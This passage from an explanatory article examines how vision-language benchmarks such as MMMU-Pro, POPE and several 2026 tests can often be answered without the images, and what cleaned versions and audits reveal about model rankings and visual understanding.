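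The scores on the cleaned tests are more informative than the number of questions removed. On the MMMU-Pro questions that none of the three models could answer blind, Gemini 3 Pro still got 72.8% right with the images, so it must have been using them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2%, about the same as guessing. Either the models could hardly read microscope images and got much of their original accuracy of over 60% from the text, or the cleaning left mostly questions that were unusually hard or had a wrong answer key.

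### Audits of many tests at once

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) checked 23,250 questions from 18 popular tests. Five text-only models answered each question eight times without the image, which reduces the effect of luck. The models averaged 51.2% accuracy on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams. The researchers removed questions that the five models got right more than 50% of the time, or more than 80% for yes/no questions, which cut 40.7% of the total.

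Another cut removed questions that nearly all of twelve models, from small to large, answered correctly with the image. A further cut removed questions with wrong, ambiguous or badly scored answers. Reviewers found defects in more than a quarter of the 695 original questions that no model had solved. The cuts left 7,262 questions, including only 15.7% of MMMU.

The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points on the smaller set, partly because the researchers had deliberately removed easy questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 66.8%. Scores on expert knowledge fell the most, from 72.9% to 40.3%, and scores on visual logic fell from 31.1% to 22.5%.

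The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This supports Hardt's view that a flawed test can still rank models correctly, though the 27 models ranged from very weak to very strong, so most of the order was easy to get right. The rankings of closely matched models were less stable, with GPT-5 falling three places and Claude Haiku 4.5 falling four. In the Mirage study, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on MMMU-Pro but trailed it by one on the cleaned version.

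In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with 540 images from 21 existing tests. On the original questions, six open models scored between 40% and 69% with the image and between 5% and 9% without it. The main reason is probably the format, since the models seem to have had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. The six models were also fairly small, with less knowledge to draw on. Singla and colleagues did not run the blind test on commercial models because of the cost.

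They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions from the image alone. Commercial models scored between 27% and 36% on these, far below their scores on the original questions. The new questions, which require looking carefully at the image, were also hard for Gemini, and human reviewers had to correct the answers it supplied for 43% of them.

### Shortcuts that a blind test misses

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied POPE, a yes/no test of whether an object is in a picture. Without the image, seven open models did little better than chance, so by the usual standard POPE requires seeing the image. But when the researchers randomly discarded three quarters of the pieces a model divides the image into, the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3%, and that of two others did not decline steadily. The pieces may have shared information before some were discarded,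 which would reduce the loss of accuracy.

Lan and colleagues therefore used an image generator to replace the object each question asked about with something else. The right answer was now always "no", yet the models still said "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. They seem to have relied on the rest of the scene, as in the tennis court example.

In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found another shortcut of this sort in their own test of Polish culture and language. While writing the 2,366 questions, they gave them to models without the images, and rewrote or dropped those the models could answer. GPT-5.4 still scored 27.9% on the finished test without the images, compared with 65.9% with them. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 65.6% to 17.9%, close to the random score of 16.8%.

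When the question was removed but the image and answer options were kept, Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 53.0% on multiple-choice items, compared with 61.3% with the question. Although the test requires the image, many of its multiple-choice items hardly require the question. For example, if the image shows a castle and only one option names a castle, a model may not need the question to choose that option.

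### What the newest models score

The newest models still make many mistakes on hard images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks about scientific images and lets them run code and zoom in on details. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 59%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same.

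*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests what people understand about a scene without being told, such as where someone came from or whether something would fit. Its developers ran a model three times on each of the 522 tasks without the images. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. Tossing a coin on two-option questions would produce about ten tasks passed every time for every 67 passed at least once, so the blind score is no better than luck. A few questions could be answered from their wording, such as one that mentions rescue workers clearing a muddy channel and asks what probably caused it.

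Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows some of the tasks that current models fail. Asked whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on three attempts that there was too little space, although there were gaps. They also described the taut chains on a horse-drawn plough as slack. Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, picked these examples, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

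*HumanVQA* (2026), which asks easier questions, compares models with people who saw the pictures under controlled conditions. Models scored between 49% and 60% without the image and between 57% and 94% with it. Scores varied much more with the image, so most of the difference between good and bad models on this test comes from how well they use the picture.

### Faulty tests and incapable models

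One reply to the critics is that knowledge is part of the ability being tested. A radiologist knows which conditions are common before looking at a scan, and a person estimating the height of a refrigerator starts from the usual height. If MMMU is a test of expertise, a model that answers half of it from memory has some of that expertise. This is a good reason not to treat GPT-4o's 52.3% as proof that MMMU is worthless. But the same knowledge would earn the same marks in a written exam without pictures, so the full score still can't be taken as a measure of visual understanding. The reply also doesn't apply to statistical shortcuts. For example, books are usually the closer object in CV-Bench, and a model that exploits this has learned a pattern in the benchmark rather than a fact about books.

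Brown and colleagues let the designer decide whether to rewrite a guessable question or accept it. Designers can also write questions that require both knowledge and the image. Many of the Polish questions require both, since a model has to recognize what is in the picture before it can use its knowledge of Poland.

A high blind score is more a fault of the test than of the model, since Gemini 3 Pro's 72.8% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro shows that it can use images. Mirages, in which a model answers as if it had seen an image it never received, are a fault in the model. A better test would not stop a model from diagnosing melanoma when a patient's photograph has failed to upload.

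A score that stays the same with and without the image is the hardest case to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) has three tasks, out of 13, on which removing the images barely changed the scores. On a multiple-choice version of a task about volume, where the layout never varied and guessing would score 20%, Gemma 4 31B got 100% without images, so that test is faulty. But a model that scores equally badly both ways may be unable to see what the question asks about and fall back on the most common answer.

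Training can help separate the two explanations. Singla and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on questions that need the image, and left the part that processes images unchanged. On 200 questions from other sources, its score rose from 40.9% to as much as 58.4%. The language part of the model must already have been receiving the visual information without making full use of it. The sample is small and covers only one model, but the gain implies that at least some of the questions can be answered by looking at the image.
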